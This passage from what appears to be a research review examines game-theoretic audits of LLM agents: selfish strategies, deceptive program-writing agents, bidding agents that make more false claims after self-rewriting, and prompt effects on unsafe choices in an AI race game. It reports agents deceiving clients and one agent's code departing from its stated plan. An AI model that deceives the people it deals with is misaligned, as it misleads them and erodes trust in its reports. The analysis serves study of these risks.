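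The study does not test whether the selfish strategies are best responses, and imitation can spread strategies that aren't best responses. Suppose a collective-risk group has exactly the contributors it needs. Each contributor earns 2 and each free-rider earns 3, so a contributor who compares results will want to copy a free-rider. But if the contributor had switched, the group would have missed its target and the contributor would have earned only 1. Users in the simulation compare themselves only with other people, so they don't check what they could have earned by switching, as a best-response test requires. The dominance test can't be applied to the twenty-round strategies without a table of payoffs for each mix of types.

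The label "selfish" is also a poor predictor of harm. When the researchers made selection four times as strong, 88% of users in the common-pool groups of four ended up selfish, nearly all of them with Gemini. Welfare rose from 91% to 94%, because Gemini's selfish strategies happened to conserve the resource well in small groups. An auditor has to measure how a strategy affects others and not rely on the word in its prompt.

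### Deceptive agents that can read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code while it plays. The language model Kimi-K2 writes a new program in each of ten "meta-rounds" after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. The paper compares agents with three different objectives. Cooperative agents try to maximise their score without deceiving or harming the opponent, deceptive agents try to maximise it and are allowed to deceive, and plain agents try only to maximise it and defend themselves.

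The two games are the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs between the three objectives into replicator dynamics. In the Coin Game, every path led to a population of plain agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable. (The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket, so population shares would not add up to 1, but the description in words is the standard one.)

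The paper shows its payoffs only in a chart, so the linear program can't be run on them, but the dynamics allow some conclusions. A population that is stable under replicator dynamics is always a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the deceptive objective is therefore a best response to itself, so it is not strictly dominated. The same is true of the plain objective in the Coin Game. The dynamics selected against deceptive agents there, but they may still be undominated, since a strategy can die out and yet be the best reply to some mixture of opponents. These conclusions rest on ten runs per pairing, and the paper gives no margin of error for the direction of the paths.

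The definition of deception narrows the result further. An agent counts as deceptive if its prompt says that, where it benefits, "you may consider how to mislead or deceive your opponent", even if it then submits an honest tit-for-tat program. The Prisoner's Dilemma result therefore shows that agents permitted to deceive survive, which is not quite the same as showing that deception survives. GPT-4o, which classified the programs, found that only agents given this prompt used feints often, but they did not score much better than their opponents.

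An agent's code can differ from its stated strategy. In one published example, a deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to simulate its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that would look like a simple rule. The program it wrote simulates the opponent but has no decoy. An auditor who classified the agent by its plan would have recorded a deception that was missing from the code.

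Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, neither player could gain by submitting *any* other program. Their table covers three objectives for one model, so it can show only that no agent would gain by switching to one of the other two objectives. They suggest using policy-space response oracles in future work, which would add the missing step of training programs to beat the ones that survived.

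### A drift towards deception in bidding

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about deception, calling it an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In their Bidding Arena, two language-model agents compete for a client's contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and schedule, and the client sees only what the bidders say. GPT-4o plays the client, and a second copy that can see the profiles counts the false claims. The experiment uses 50 scenarios and six models. After a session, an agent reflects and rewrites its instructions. Some agents reflect freely, while others are steered towards honesty or deception.

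When the prompts didn't mention deception, this is how the six models changed:

| Measure | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The agents won far more often and deceived somewhat more often. The experiment had only one rewrite, so it can show the direction of change but not where the change would end. The agents had also seen their opponents' bids, so they may have won more because they had learned to bid better in other ways.

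Evolutionary stability has an exact definition. A strategy $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if every alternative $\tau$ either earns less against $\sigma$ than $\sigma$ does, or earns the same against $\sigma$ but less than $\sigma$ against $\tau$:

$$u(\sigma,\sigma) > u(\tau,\sigma), \quad \text{or} \quad u(\sigma,\sigma) = u(\tau,\sigma) \text{ and } u(\sigma,\tau) > u(\tau,\tau).$$

In an arena with two bidders, one winner and profiles that are swapped between them for fairness, testing whether deception survives would require only the probability $w$ that a deceptive bidder beats an honest one. Two bidders of the same kind each win half the time. Switching from honesty to deception therefore changes a bidder's chance of winning from $1/2$ to $w$ against an honest rival, and from $1-w$ to $1/2$ against a deceptive one. The change is $w - 1/2$ in both cases, so deception strictly dominates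 honesty and is evolutionarily stable if $w$ is above one half, and honesty dominates if $w$ is below it. Win rates before and after a rewrite don't reveal $w$, so the results show a trend but don't establish an equilibrium.

Honest bidders to test against would also be hard to find. Ying and colleagues report that Gemini and Kimi, when steered towards honesty, made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that reflected freely. They interpret this as a sign that honest agents need more intense rhetoric, but the measure counts false claims, so these agents weren't honest. Gemini won every contract in the honesty-steered condition.

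The evidence that deception transfers better is more direct. When agents used strategies developed in one scenario in nine new ones, Gemini and Qwen won all nine after deception-guided rewriting, while Qwen won only two thirds after honesty-guided rewriting. But explicitly allowing deception didn't help in extended bidding, where the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and the same in the seventh.

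The client's behaviour limits all of these results. GPT-4o, as the client, chooses once, based only on the bids, and is never told whether the winner delivered. A real client could check references or refuse to pay. Deception helps the deceiver only while the other side can be deceived, as with the traders who learn from an order book that a spoofer can manipulate. This experiment gives the client no chance to adapt.

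### Prompts and replaced models

Each of these verdicts applies to a model under a particular prompt, and small changes to the prompt can produce a different strategy. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), language models played the AI race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Human players averaged 56%. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, roughly in line with the race's equilibria.

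A sentence about the company executive's attitude to risk could outweigh these differences between models. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test with a smaller model, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game, with identical payoffs, as different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's play compared with an abstract description, by as much as 34 percentage points, when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe.

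That smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. We therefore can't infer from its unsafe choices that it judged unsafe development to be advantageous. The payoff table still measures the payoffs such an agent receives, and a dominance test on that table is still valid, but the test describes the consequences of the agent's behaviour and not the reasons for it.

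Changing a single word in the prompt can move a strategy closer to the selfish ones. The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude. In the common-pool game, for all three models, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". An auditor who enters each wording as a separate row can see whether a verdict holds across wordings, whereas pooling them hides the most dangerous one in an average.

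Replacing a model adds strategies to both the rows and columns of the payoff table, so it can change whether a strategy is dominated, in either direction. Removing an old model can also change this. Among ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies, aggression is undominated only because some opponents are aggressive. Without those opponents, cooperation would strictly dominate it by at least 0.73 per round.

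A modest improvement could have the opposite effect. Under the Refine prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies are strictly dominated. If a newer model's aggressive strategies earned about 0.35 more per round against the existing aggressive ones, they would no longer be strictly dominated. The Refine prompt, which only has the same model criticise and rewrite its work, raised the aggressive type's payoff against cooperative opponents by 0.48.
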